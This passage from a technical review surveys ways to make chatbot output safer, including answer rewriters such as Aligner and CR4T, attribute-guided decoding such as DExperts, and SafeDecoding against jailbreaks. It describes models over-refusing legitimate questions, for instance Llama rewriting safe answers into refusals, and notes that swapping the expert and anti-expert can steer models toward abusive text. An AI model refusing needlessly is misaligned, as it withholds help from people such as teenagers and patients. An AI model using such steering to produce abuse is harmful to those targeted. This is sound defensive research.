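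The researchers generated four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and trained a model on them, along with ordinary helpful answers, so that it would answer safely at the first attempt. Users did not have to wait while answers were revised.

### A small model that corrects a large one

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate small model to rewrite the main model's answers. Each training example has a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Several open models wrote the original answers. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised them according to written principles, leaving an answer alone if it was already good. The dataset has about 50,000 examples from 27,000 questions.

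Training minimises

L = −E[log μ(y꜀ | y₀, x)]

where μ is the probability that Aligner assigns to the corrected answer when it has the original answer and the question in front of it, and E is the average over the dataset. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. If Aligner gives a corrected answer a probability of 0.1, the loss on that example is 2.3, and if training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.7. (Real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities, but the principle is the same.)

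Ji and colleagues first trained Aligner to copy the original answer, then to correct it. This warm-up phase improved the final results, and copying is a sensible default because many of the answers Aligner receives will need no correction. They also found a direction in Aligner's hidden activations that controls how much it changes an answer. Adding or subtracting this vector moved the output smoothly between plain copying and heavy correction.

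Aligner needs only the text of an answer, so it can correct answers from models that its developers cannot access. The researchers tested it on eleven models, and these are some of the results for the seven-billion-parameter version. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA both consist largely of questions that invite harmful answers.

| Model being corrected | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA |
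|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | +47.0% | +70.7% | +34.9% | +38.2% |
| Claude 2 | +30.3% | +42.1% | +58.4% | +69.4% |
| GPT-4 | +25.8% | +28.0% | +18.6% | +16.3% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +2.4% | +4.1% | +5.2% | −6.6% |
| Average of all eleven | +21.2% | +26.4% | +27.6% | +16.1% |

These percentages appear to be net win rates, which a follow-up by some of the same researchers defines as the share of comparisons that the corrected answer wins minus the share it loses. On that reading, GPT-4's +28.0% means that the judge preferred the corrected answer for harmlessness 28 percentage points more often than the original. It doesn't measure how many of GPT-4's original answers were harmful.

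Aligner helped most with models whose answers needed the most correction. It greatly improved the answers of Alpaca, which had no safety training, but barely changed those of Llama 2 70B Chat, which had plenty. GPT-4's room for improvement was less obvious. Some of its refusals had scored badly on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and Aligner improved them by adding information.

The abstract gives an average helpfulness gain of 68.9%, but the results section gives 21.9%. The full results support both figures. The first is the average for empathy in conversation and reasoning about dialogues, and the second is the average for the two sets of harmful questions, which makes it the relevant one for safety work.

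Ji and colleagues also compared Aligner with prompts that ask the main model to critique and revise its own answer while the user waits. They write that Aligner did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but their figures are mixed. Aligner improved GPT-4's harmlessness more than the Constitutional AI prompts did (26.9% against 9.7%) but improved its helpfulness slightly less (17.5% against 20.0%). For Llama 2 13B Chat, the Constitutional AI prompts improved harmlessness more than Aligner did (27.4% against 19.5%).

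### Shortening the wait

With Aligner, the user sees nothing until the main model has finished its answer. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects one sentence at a time instead. The main model writes a sentence, a small corrector copies or rewrites it, and the main model continues from the corrected version. The first words arrive about ten times sooner than with Aligner, and a good correction can also steer the rest of the answer. But the system may show a sentence before it's clear where the answer is heading, and it can't take that sentence back.

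The safety results are shaky. The abstract reports that a corrector with two billion parameters improved the harmlessness of Llama 2 70B Chat by 36.0%. This was the best of eleven results, one for each number of correction rounds tested. Six of the first seven were negative, the lowest at −32.7%, which means the judge usually found the uncorrected answers safer. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation, which also casts doubt on the 36.0%.

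Stream Aligner's comparison with the original Aligner also looks unfair. The scores it lists for Aligner, 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness, are exactly those Ji and colleagues reported for HarmfulQA, but Stream Aligner's own test questions came from a different dataset.

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, address the delay differently, by adding seven small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to the model that wrote the answer. One adapter is a router that classifies the harm in the answer. The other six are correctors for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and general harm.

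A separate corrector has to process the whole conversation before it can write anything, which takes longer as the conversation grows. Adapters that switch on only after a special sequence in the text can reuse the computations that the main model has already stored. In a five-turn test, their delay before the first word stayed constant, while the delay with ordinary adapters kept growing. Unlike Aligner, they require the operator to have access to the model's weights.

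The router scored above 80% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The labels came from another guard model, so the score partly measures agreement with that model. A misrouted answer gets the wrong correction, and an answer that is both violent and bigoted gets only one correction.

The benefit of training the correctors is also unclear. When Campbell and colleagues prompted the same Granite models to fix the answers, without first training them to do so, judges rated the results about as highly. One reason may be the training data, which pairs each harmful answer with a safe answer to the same question instead of an edited version of the harmful one. A corrector trained this way learns to replace answers, which a general chat model can already do.

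### Rewriting refusals as well as unsafe answers

All these systems treat an unsafe answer as the problem. In *CR4T* (Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers), An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a refusal can also be a failure, particularly when the user is a teenager. A fourteen-year-old who asks about self-harm and is told "I cannot answer that" gets no help from the chatbot. Their system therefore rewrites refusals as well as unsafe answers.

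A small classifier first assigns the user's prompt to one of five risk domains, with about 85% accuracy. The chatbot then drafts an answer, and detectors check it for unsafe content and refusals. Acceptable drafts go straight to the user, and the rest go to the rewriter with their domain's rules about what to remove and insert. The last column gives the share of flagged answers that became safe and were no longer refusals.

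| Domain | The rewriter removes | The rewriter inserts | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content and boundaries | Explicit descriptions, exploitation, requests for explicit images | Clear personal boundaries, advice to talk to a trusted adult | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Toxicity and social harm | Abuse, threats, harassment, rumours | Respectful wording, ways to calm a conflict | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| Self-harm and mental health | Methods, doses, instructions | Recognition of distress, ways to cope and find support | 21 of 29 (72%) |
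| Risky and illegal behaviour | Guidance for dangerous or unlawful acts | Likely consequences, safer and lawful alternatives | 66 of 107 (62%) |
| Substance use | Advice on obtaining, using or hiding substances | Non-judgemental health information, sources of support | 37 of 58 (64%) |

The test used 513 prompts. Most came from two collections of risky questions that children might ask, and 20 were harmless prompts included to check for needless rewriting. Four models each answered every prompt, giving 2,052 answers. The detectors flagged 262 answers, and CR4T recovered 177 of those (67.6%).

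That headline figure mostly reflects refusals, which made up 237 of the 262 flagged answers. The other 25 were unsafe. After rewriting, 77 refusals and 8 unsafe answers remained. The drop from 25 to 8 is encouraging, but 25 answers is a small sample for a safety claim. The count also relies on Llama Guard, a guard model not designed with teenagers in mind, so harmful advice that it failed to flag counts as safe both before and after rewriting.

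Riskier behaviour was the hardest domain to repair. An and colleagues suggest that many of its prompts involved manipulation or subtle pressure, which is hard to redirect in a single reply. Toxicity was the easiest, as one would expect if rewriting mainly changes the wording.

Two judge models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, scored the flagged answers from 1 to 5 before and after rewriting. Constructive guidance rose from 3.65 to 4.09 and informational value from 3.54 to 3.93. Guidance improved most in self-harm answers, by 0.66 points. These improvements are real but modest. The starting scores are surprisingly high for a set made up almost entirely of refusals, which suggests that many of the refusals already contained some useful guidance. An and colleagues have not tested the system with teenagers, so it is unknown whether the new answers would keep them talking or get them to seek help.

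### Rewriting every answer

A simpler system would have no detector and would rewrite every answer. An and colleagues tested this too, and it did worse than targeted rewriting. It left 0.73% of answers unsafe and 9.11% as refusals, compared with 0.39% and 3.75% for targeted rewriting. Without any rewriting, the figures were 1.22% and 11.65%.

The averages hide very different reactions from the four models:

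| Model | Refusals, no rewriting | Refusals, all answers rewritten | Unsafe, no rewriting | Unsafe, all answers rewritten | Recovered by targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.52% | 0.97% | 0.78% | 0.39% | 95 of 99 (96%) |
| Mistral 7B | 9.94% | 4.68% | 2.92% | 1.36% | 46 of 66 (70%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.35% | 24.76% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 31 of 91 (34%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.39% | 6.04% | 0.78% | 1.17% | 5 of 6 (83%) |

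Universal rewriting nearly eliminated Qwen's refusals but raised Llama's from 89 to 127, so at least 38 Llama answers that weren't refusals became refusals. An and colleagues attribute this to Llama's cautious training, though they didn't test that explanation. The explanation is plausible if each model rewrote its own answers, as the description of the system suggests. The rewriting prompt gives the model the risky question again with a list of dangers to remove, so a cautious model may refuse a question it had already answered safely. Targeted rewriting avoids this by leaving safe answers unchanged.

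Llama's tendency to refuse also explains most of the failures of targeted rewriting. Llama produced 60 of the 85 answers that CR4T couldn't recover, and without Llama the recovery rate would have been 85%. Operators would benefit from choosing a rewriter that isn't prone to refusing, whichever model writes the drafts.

GPT-OSS-20B is the newest of the four models, and only 6 of its 513 answers needed fixing. Rewriting all 513 added 29 refusals and two unsafe answers. As models get better at answering the first time, the case for rewriting every answer gets weaker, because more of the answers are already good and could be made worse.

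### Changing only part of the text

Two systems from 2026 intervene in a more limited way than a full rewrite of the finished answer. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, have a model monitor its own output as it writes, in a process they call self-reflective detoxification. The model first produces a lot of text and flags expressions in it that seem toxic. The most frequent ones, typically 50, form its "signal list". Each new word then goes through up to three steps:

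1. If the word isn't on the list, the model simply carries on.
2. If it is, the model judges whether the sentence is toxic in context.
3. If the sentence is toxic, the model rewrites it and continues from the new version.

The list saves computation because the model does the extra reasoning only when a suspicious word appears. However, the method can miss unsafe text that contains none of the listed words. The advice about heart tablets, for example, would probably never trigger the check.

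The rewrites were almost never toxic, with at most 0.02% scoring above 50% on Perspective API. As in Constitutional AI, they then served as training data. After the models learned to prefer the rewrites to the originals, the share of toxic outputs on a set of prompts about minority groups fell from 34–40% to 8–22%, depending on the model. Training on the human-written ParaDetox pairs lowered it only to 16–34%. The self-generated pairs had an advantage because their prompts came from the same dataset as the test.

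These rewrites also differ more from the original text, with a content similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.93 for the ParaDetox pairs, whose writers changed as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues say this is deliberate, because rewriting whole sentences makes the text more natural. Their joint scores are hard to use as evidence either way. They report a joint score of 0.77 for the rewrites of ParaDetox's sentences, but the product of their three component scores is only 0.56.

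Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, edit a handful of chosen tokens. Their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. To judge a text x, it estimates how probable the text is under each label and takes the difference:

s = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

A positive score means that the "unsafe" label explains the text better. To find the words responsible, the system masks each token in turn and recalculates the score. Suppose a request scores 3.0, and masking the word "cause" lowers the score to 0.5 (both numbers are invented). That token's risk is the difference, 2.5. If no other token has a higher risk, the model replaces this one first, using a word that fits the "safe" label. A different guard model checks the result, and the process repeats until that guard accepts the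 text or the token budget runs out.

Lek and colleagues tried this on users' prompts, not on chatbots' answers, though the same technique could in principle edit an answer. These are the shares of unsafe prompts that the checking model came to accept:

| Tokens the system may replace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts converted to safe | 37.6% | 47.9% | 53.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |

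One word was enough for more than a third of the prompts, and each extra word helped less. With five tokens, the success rate was 99% on XSTest, 55% on ToxicChat and only 17% on OpenAI's moderation data. XSTest's prompts are short and often depend on a single word. The three rates average 57.0%, not the published 60.7%, so at least one of the published numbers is wrong.

The new text can also pass a guard model without being useful. In one example, a request for the best ways to "cause the end of the world" becomes a request for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe", which is safe but isn't what the user asked for. Like the older word-replacement systems, this one looks for something harmless that fits the gap. Lek and colleagues describe the rewriting as a proof of concept and acknowledge that testing tokens one by one takes additional computation.

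### When to refuse and when to rewrite

A refusal is quick, predictable and cheap to run. The operator can write it in advance and have a lawyer check it, and it contains no new advice that could be wrong. A rewriter is another language model that can make mistakes, and it is used on the questions where mistakes do the most damage. For some requests, the original answer also has no safe, useful content to keep. The revised wifi answer, for example, is a refusal with reasons attached, and an operator could get much the same result from a good template.

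Rewriting makes more sense when the question has a safe answer and the draft failed to give it. Someone asking about their heart tablets needs correct advice, and so does a teenager asking about drugs or self-harm. A refusal leaves them without it, and they may well ask a less careful source instead. All the evidence that rewriting helps such users comes from model judges, but the argument for it doesn't depend much on the exact scores.

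Checking the whole draft before showing it delays every user, including those whose drafts pass. Suppose, for illustration, that drafting takes eight seconds, checking takes half a second and rewriting takes another eight. A user whose draft fails waits 8.5 seconds for a refusal or 16.5 for a rewrite. A user whose draft passes also waits 8.5 seconds, but could have started reading almost immediately without the check. Refusing instead of rewriting doesn't avoid this delay, because the system still has to check the whole draft. Checking sentence by sentence shortens the wait but gives the detector less context.

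The added computation depends mainly on how often the rewriter runs. CR4T rewrote 12.8% of answers on a test made up almost entirely of risky prompts, so the share should be much lower in ordinary use. Aligner runs a second model on every answer.

Both options depend on the detector, which can let a harmful answer through unchanged or trigger an unnecessary intervention on a harmless one. Some decoding methods can limit unnecessary interventions by design, but this pipeline cannot. False alarms can be common. In a comparison of guard models by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 95% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard was right on 88%, WildGuard on 77%, and the smaller Granite Guardian model on only 28%.

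A false alarm does less damage if the system rewrites the flagged answer instead of refusing. A refusal discards the whole answer, but a rewriter that tends to copy its input, as Aligner does, may return it nearly intact. An operator who uses rewriting can therefore make the detector more sensitive and catch more harmful answers, provided that the rewriter refuses less readily than Llama 3.1 8B.

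Some detectors' ratings of an answer are wrongly influenced by the question. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. In a rewriting pipeline, such a detector would keep flagging good answers to dangerous questions, including the rewriter's own. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and answers, showed almost no change.

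## Reweighting the next word with an attribute model

A system can also act earlier, before it adds each word to the answer. The crude filter in the printer example did this by banning "idiot", but that only made "fool" more likely. A better method uses an attribute model, which estimates, for every candidate word, how likely the text is to turn out non-toxic if the language model picks that word. Researchers built several attribute models between 2019 and 2021, and one formula describes most of them.

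### The rule behind the methods

Let *a* stand for the attribute "non-toxic" and *x* for a candidate next word. The base model supplies p(x | prefix). The goal is p(x | prefix, a), the probability of *x* among the texts that end up non-toxic. Bayes' theorem relates the two:

p(x | prefix, a) = p(x | prefix) × p(a | prefix, x) / p(a | prefix)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a program can ignore it and simply rescale the products until they sum to one. Most methods also raise the attribute term to a power w, which sets the strength of the control. With ∝ meaning "proportional to", the rule becomes:

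p(x | prefix, a) ∝ p(x | prefix) × p(a | prefix, x)^w

Here it is at work on three invented candidates:

| Word | Base probability | Chance of a non-toxic text | Result, w = 1 | Result, w = 2 | Result, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

For w = 1, the products are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.16. They sum to 0.48, the base model's chance of producing a non-toxic text. Dividing each product by 0.48 gives the results in the table.

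If the attribute estimates were perfect, w = 1 would produce the same texts you'd get by letting the model write freely and discarding every toxic result. Any other value of w departs from Bayes' theorem. Raising w from 1 to 2 removes most of word A's remaining probability. Raising it from 2 to 10 has almost no further effect on A and mainly moves probability from C to B, although both are harmless. Strong control therefore overrides the base model's preferences even among harmless words, and the text's fluency depends on those preferences.

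### PPLM and FUDGE

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a small toxicity classifier to GPT-2. Their method, PPLM, doesn't multiply probabilities directly. It changes the model's hidden states until the probabilities come out differently. For each new word, it goes through these steps:

1. The model processes the prefix, and the classifier estimates the attribute from the hidden states.
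2. The program computes the gradient of that estimate, which shows how to change the stored states from earlier words to make a non-toxic text more likely. It moves them a small step in that direction.
3. It repeats the update, for 3 to 10 steps in all.
4. The model runs again on the altered states and the program draws the next word.

Without further restraint, this quickly leads to nonsense that happens to satisfy the classifier. PPLM guards against such output by penalizing large shifts from the original word probabilities and by drawing each word from a blend of the altered and original distributions.

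The results depended heavily on the prompt. With prompts optimised to provoke racist output, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary one-word prompts, it fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

PPLM's classifier evaluates only one word ahead. For *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict the label of the finished text. They cut each labelled training text at every position and gave each resulting beginning the label of the whole text. If "It isn't plugged in, you idiot" is labelled "toxic", then so are "It isn't" and "It isn't plugged in, you". Over many examples, the classifier learns how often a given beginning leads to a toxic text. FUDGE scores the 200 most probable next words this way and multiplies each word's score by its base probability. It uses w = 1 in the rule because Yang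 and Klein chose not to depart from Bayes' theorem.

They tested FUDGE on poetry, topic and formality, not on toxicity, but the poetry test shows the value of looking ahead. Given the first line of a couplet, the system had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for PPLM. In one couplet it had to rhyme with "fear", and it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would land on the tenth syllable. In the printer example, looking ahead in the same way could lower the probability of "you" before any insult has appeared.

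### GeDi and DExperts

FUDGE's classifier has to assess each candidate separately, which would be very slow for a whole vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score all of them at once. They trained a language model on texts that each began with a label, "toxic" or "non-toxic". Given a label, this class-conditioned model predicts the next word as it would appear in that kind of text. GeDi runs it once with each label and applies Bayes' theorem a second time. If both labels are equally common, then

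p(a | prefix, x) = P(prefix, x | non-toxic) / [P(prefix, x | non-toxic) + P(prefix, x | toxic)]

A word that is equally probable under both labels doesn't change the estimate, so quirks of the training data largely cancel out. Krause and colleagues give the example of a model trained on film reviews. "Cinematic" is common in both positive and negative reviews, so the comparison doesn't push every text towards films.

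In practice, GeDi adjusts the estimate for text length, uses a weight w above 1, and removes some low-scoring words. Krause and colleagues used a 345-million-parameter model to guide a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Raters scored 100 samples from each system for toxicity from 1 to 3 and for linguistic quality from 1 to 4. GeDi lowered average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 and raised average quality from 3.23 to 3.44.

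Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, skipped the class probability. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, as an expert, and another on toxic comments, as an anti-expert. All the models produce logits, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, expert and anti-expert, DExperts draws the next word from

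softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

which is the same as

p(x | prefix) × [p⁺(x | prefix) / p⁻(x | prefix)]^α

after rescaling. MaRCo later used this arithmetic to rewrite sentences, as ParaGeDi did with GeDi's.

The DExperts formula is closely related to the Bayes rule. If the expert and anti-expert were perfect models of non-toxic and toxic text, their ratio would be proportional to the *odds* of a non-toxic result, p(a) / (1 − p(a)), whereas the other methods use the probability p(a). The odds vary much more between words than the probabilities do. For words A, B and C they are 0.11, 9 and 4, so α = 1 gives final probabilities of about 0.02, 0.76 and 0.23. Setting α = 2, as Liu and colleagues did, raises B's probability to 0.88. DExperts is therefore a much stronger intervention than the Bayes rule at the same setting.

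To protect fluency, DExperts keeps only the words that top-p sampling would allow from the base model, then applies the correction to those. The experts can therefore rerank plausible words but can't add implausible ones.

### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the collection by Gehman and colleagues. They used GPT-2 Large as the base model and generated 25 continuations per prompt. PPLM was so slow that they tested it on only 1,000 prompts. "Further training" means training GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% of a large web corpus. Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the length of the text.

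| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Expert on its own | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Further training | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.80 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.82 |
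| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

DExperts cut the toxicity probability by about three quarters, with a moderate rise in perplexity and almost no loss of diversity. PPLM barely reduced it.

Most of the reduction in toxicity in DExperts comes from the contrast between its two small models, the expert and the anti-expert. The non-toxic expert alone produced text nearly as toxic as GPT-2's, probably because it had learned from online comments, which are often rough even when they aren't abusive. The anti-expert was useful even without an expert. Training on 650 toxic comments for about three minutes was enough to bring DExperts roughly level with GeDi.

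Small experts worked about as well as large ones, so they can use much less compute than the model they steer. They could also steer a model whose internals Liu and colleagues could not access. OpenAI's interface provided only the 100 most probable words at each step, but reweighting those lowered the toxicity probability of a small GPT-3 model from 0.515 to 0.111.

Human raters saw a much smaller improvement. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. The figures are compatible because the raters compared single continuations rather than the worst of 25, and most of GPT-2's continuations are harmless.

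Toxic prompts are harder to handle. *PG-CE* (2025) compares several controllers on GPT-2 Large. In its tests, DExperts lowered the toxicity probability from 38.2% to 10.0% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 84.2% to 42.2% on toxic ones. GeDi did worse than DExperts on non-toxic prompts (24.8%) but better on toxic ones (34.2%). DExperts also nearly tripled GPT-2's perplexity on both sets, whereas the 2021 results showed a rise of about a quarter. GPT-2's perplexity without DExperts was less than half the 2021 figure, so the two teams presumably sampled text differently, which makes it hard to tell how much DExperts reduces fluency.

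Some newer comparisons are misleading because they reuse the 2021 numbers. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) gives GPT-2 a toxicity probability of 0.254 but repeats the old figures for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts. Read literally, its table shows PPLM doubling GPT-2's toxicity to 0.518. The mismatch is most likely due to changes in Perspective API between the two sets of measurements. The paper's own method, which uses a statistical model to estimate how the text will continue, reached 0.015, a 94% drop from the new GPT-2 baseline. DExperts achieved a 75% drop from the old baseline, so the new method is probably a real improvement, but a smaller one than the table suggests.

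### Attribute collapse

Raising w or α to eliminate toxicity reduces fluency, gradually at first and then abruptly. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) named this abrupt failure "attribute collapse" in *Air-Decoding*. A milder form also occurs in ordinary use. Surana and colleagues reduced DExperts' strength from 2.0 to 1.5 because the text was becoming repetitive.

Zhong and colleagues trace the collapse to words that carry no attribute. Suppose a system is steering towards positive sentiment and has written "The painting". Its positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" 0.03. Its negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. GeDi's formula then yields

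- "good": 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.909
- "of": 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05) = 0.375

"Of" is the natural continuation and is neutral about the painting's quality, yet it gets a much lower score than "good". At w = 1, "good" has an advantage of 2.4 to 1, which the base model can easily outweigh. At w = 10, the advantage is about 7,000 to 1, and the system writes "The painting good".

Air-Decoding fixes this by replacing each probability P with −1/ln P before making the comparison, which keeps the words in the same order but brings their values closer together. The four probabilities become 0.434, 0.285, 0.217 and 0.334, and the scores become 0.667 for "good" and 0.46 for "of". The advantage at w = 10 falls from 7,000 to about 40.

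On 203 difficult toxicity prompts, these were the results with a medium-sized GPT-2:

| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 30.0 | 148.5 |
| GeDi | 20.5 | 166.0 |
| DExperts | 20.0 | 58.1 |
| Air-Decoding | 18.5 | 48.3 |

Zhong and colleagues copied the PPLM and GeDi rows from an earlier paper, so the comparison with DExperts is more reliable. It shows a modest gain for their method. The gain was larger for sentiment, where their method had a perplexity of 26.7 against DExperts' 52.0 and slightly higher accuracy.

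The repair seems to work, but the example doesn't really explain why. Zhong and colleagues ran their detoxification test at w = 120, and at that strength even the reduced gap between "good" and "of" would be extremely large. They did find that the repaired system more often had words to choose from that suited both the attribute and the base model. About 10% of its top 200 candidates were also in the top 200 of both, compared with 1% without the repair. They acknowledge that they haven't established the underlying reason.

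### Short prefixes, vocabularies and cost

An attribute model has the least evidence at the start of a text. Thousands of toxic and non-toxic comments begin with "You", so a classifier that has seen only that word can do little better than guess the average. Yang and Klein give this kind of approximation as one reason FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute. Strong control makes such errors worse. Suppose two opening words are equally safe, but the classifier scores them 0.92 and 0.85. The difference hardly matters at w = 1, but at w = 20 it gives the first word an undeserved advantage of nearly five to one, and the system can't change its opening later.

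The models also have to divide text into the same tokens. DExperts adds logits entry by entry, so entry 5,000 must stand for the same token in all three models. GPT-2 experts could steer GPT-3 because the two share a vocabulary, but they couldn't steer a current model from another developer without some way to translate between vocabularies. Steering a new family of models therefore usually requires training new experts.

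Each extra model also slows generation. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT-2 alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. PPLM was about fifty times slower than GPT-2 alone, which largely explains why later work moved to the approach used by GeDi and DExperts.

Better engineering can reduce all of these problems, but it can't make an attribute model detect something it never learned. DExperts' experts learned from comments that people had marked as toxic or not, so they inherit the annotators' mistakes, including a tendency to mark minority dialects as toxic. They also learned nothing about medicine. If the base model is choosing between "stop" and "keep" in a sentence about heart tablets, the expert and anti-expert roughly agree because neither word is rude, so the base model's choice doesn't change.

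### From toxic words to refusals

The attribute term can also come from prompts, without specially trained experts. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, ran an ordinary GPT-2 model three times for each token: once normally, once after a passage of polite sentences and once after a passage of racist, sexist and vulgar ones. The last two runs serve as GeDi's two labels. The long passages took a lot of compute to process, so they trained short substitutes with nearly the same effect. A single artificial token could replace a whole passage, and the most compressed versions reduced toxicity best. Wang and colleagues list later methods that similarly contrast two opposing system prompts.

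The more important change was in the attribute itself. Developers of chat models worried less about stray insults than about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that a jailbroken model's most probable first word might be "Sure", but that words such as "Sorry" were still among its top candidates. Reordering the plausible words could therefore be enough to restore the refusal.

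To make their expert, they collected 36 harmful requests, had the model answer them, and used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that refused. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on those refusals. At each controlled step, SafeDecoding considers the words that rank highly in both models, taking at least five, and gives each the score

p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.10 and 0.70 (all invented). "Sure" scores −1.3 and "Sorry" scores 2.0, so the answer begins with "Sorry". On a harmless question the two models mostly agree, and little changes.

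SafeDecoding controls only the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest. This works for refusals because an answer that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, but it would be useless against insults, which can appear anywhere. Stopping after two tokens also limits the added time per token to 3% for Llama 2 and 7% for Vicuna, a chat model with weaker safety training.

Six kinds of jailbreak each succeeded against Vicuna 40% to 100% of the time without SafeDecoding, and at most 9% of the time with it. Llama 2 was already harder to attack, and the highest success rate against it fell from 32% to 4%. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

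These success rates come from searching answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which favors a method that works by making the model say "Sorry". Xu and colleagues also report that a model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 cases. That is 12%, though they call it rare, and a phrase search would count those answers as safe. They also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. For the two attacks that had always worked on Vicuna, the average scores fell from 4.70 to 1.12 and from 3.62 to 1.08, so most of the improvement is real.

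Later tests found larger drawbacks. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), SafeDecoding lowered one model's average answer quality from 4.11 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, a much bigger drop than Xu and colleagues had found on the same benchmark. On Gemma 2 9B, it often ended the answer before writing anything. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that, on one safety benchmark, SafeDecoding made Llama 3.1 8B refuse about 63% of the prompts it would otherwise have answered. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since such benchmarks contain harmful requests. The comparison excludes Qwen and newer Gemma models because no compatible experts existed for them.

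SafeDecoding covers a narrower kind of safety than its name suggests. Its expert model is trained to recognise dangerous requests, and asking whether you still need your heart tablets isn't one. The expert and the original model would probably both start to answer, and SafeDecoding would stop adjusting the token probabilities after two tokens, well before the bad advice appeared.

### Variations from 2025 and 2026

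Developers can also use DExperts' arithmetic as a substitute for fine-tuning a large model, which takes less compute. They fine-tune a small model, subtract the untuned version's logits from the tuned version's, and add the difference to the large model's logits. According to *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025), this can achieve up to 73% of the helpfulness gained by fine-tuning the large model. The small model needs a matching vocabulary, and attackers can use the same method with a small unsafe model. Liu and colleagues warned of this kind of misuse in 2021, since swapping the expert and anti-expert makes a detoxifying system generate abusive text.

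Much recent work on safety experts is about when to use them. *SafeThinker* (2026) extends SafeDecoding to cases where an attacker has already got the model to begin a harmful answer. The original model's predictions then differ so much from the expert's that the two may share few likely words. When the difference passes a threshold, the system uses only the expert; otherwise it blends the two models' probabilities. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) takes its expert from the same family as the original model, choosing the smallest member, which guarantees a shared vocabulary. It uses the expert only when signs of risk persist over several steps.

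Other researchers do without the expert model. *CARE* (2025) argues that contrasting models often forces a severe trade-off between safety and quality. It uses a guard model to monitor the text as it is generated, and returns to an earlier point when something looks unsafe. *TrajGuard* (2026) checks the base model's own hidden states for signs of danger.

All of these designs respond to a weakness of the original rule, which adjusts the probabilities at every step even when nothing is wrong. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, point out that steering methods often change answers that would have been safe without them. Their method uses a learned value function to decide which words to block, and limits how often it interferes with a safe answer.

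## Choosing words by the predicted safety of the whole answer

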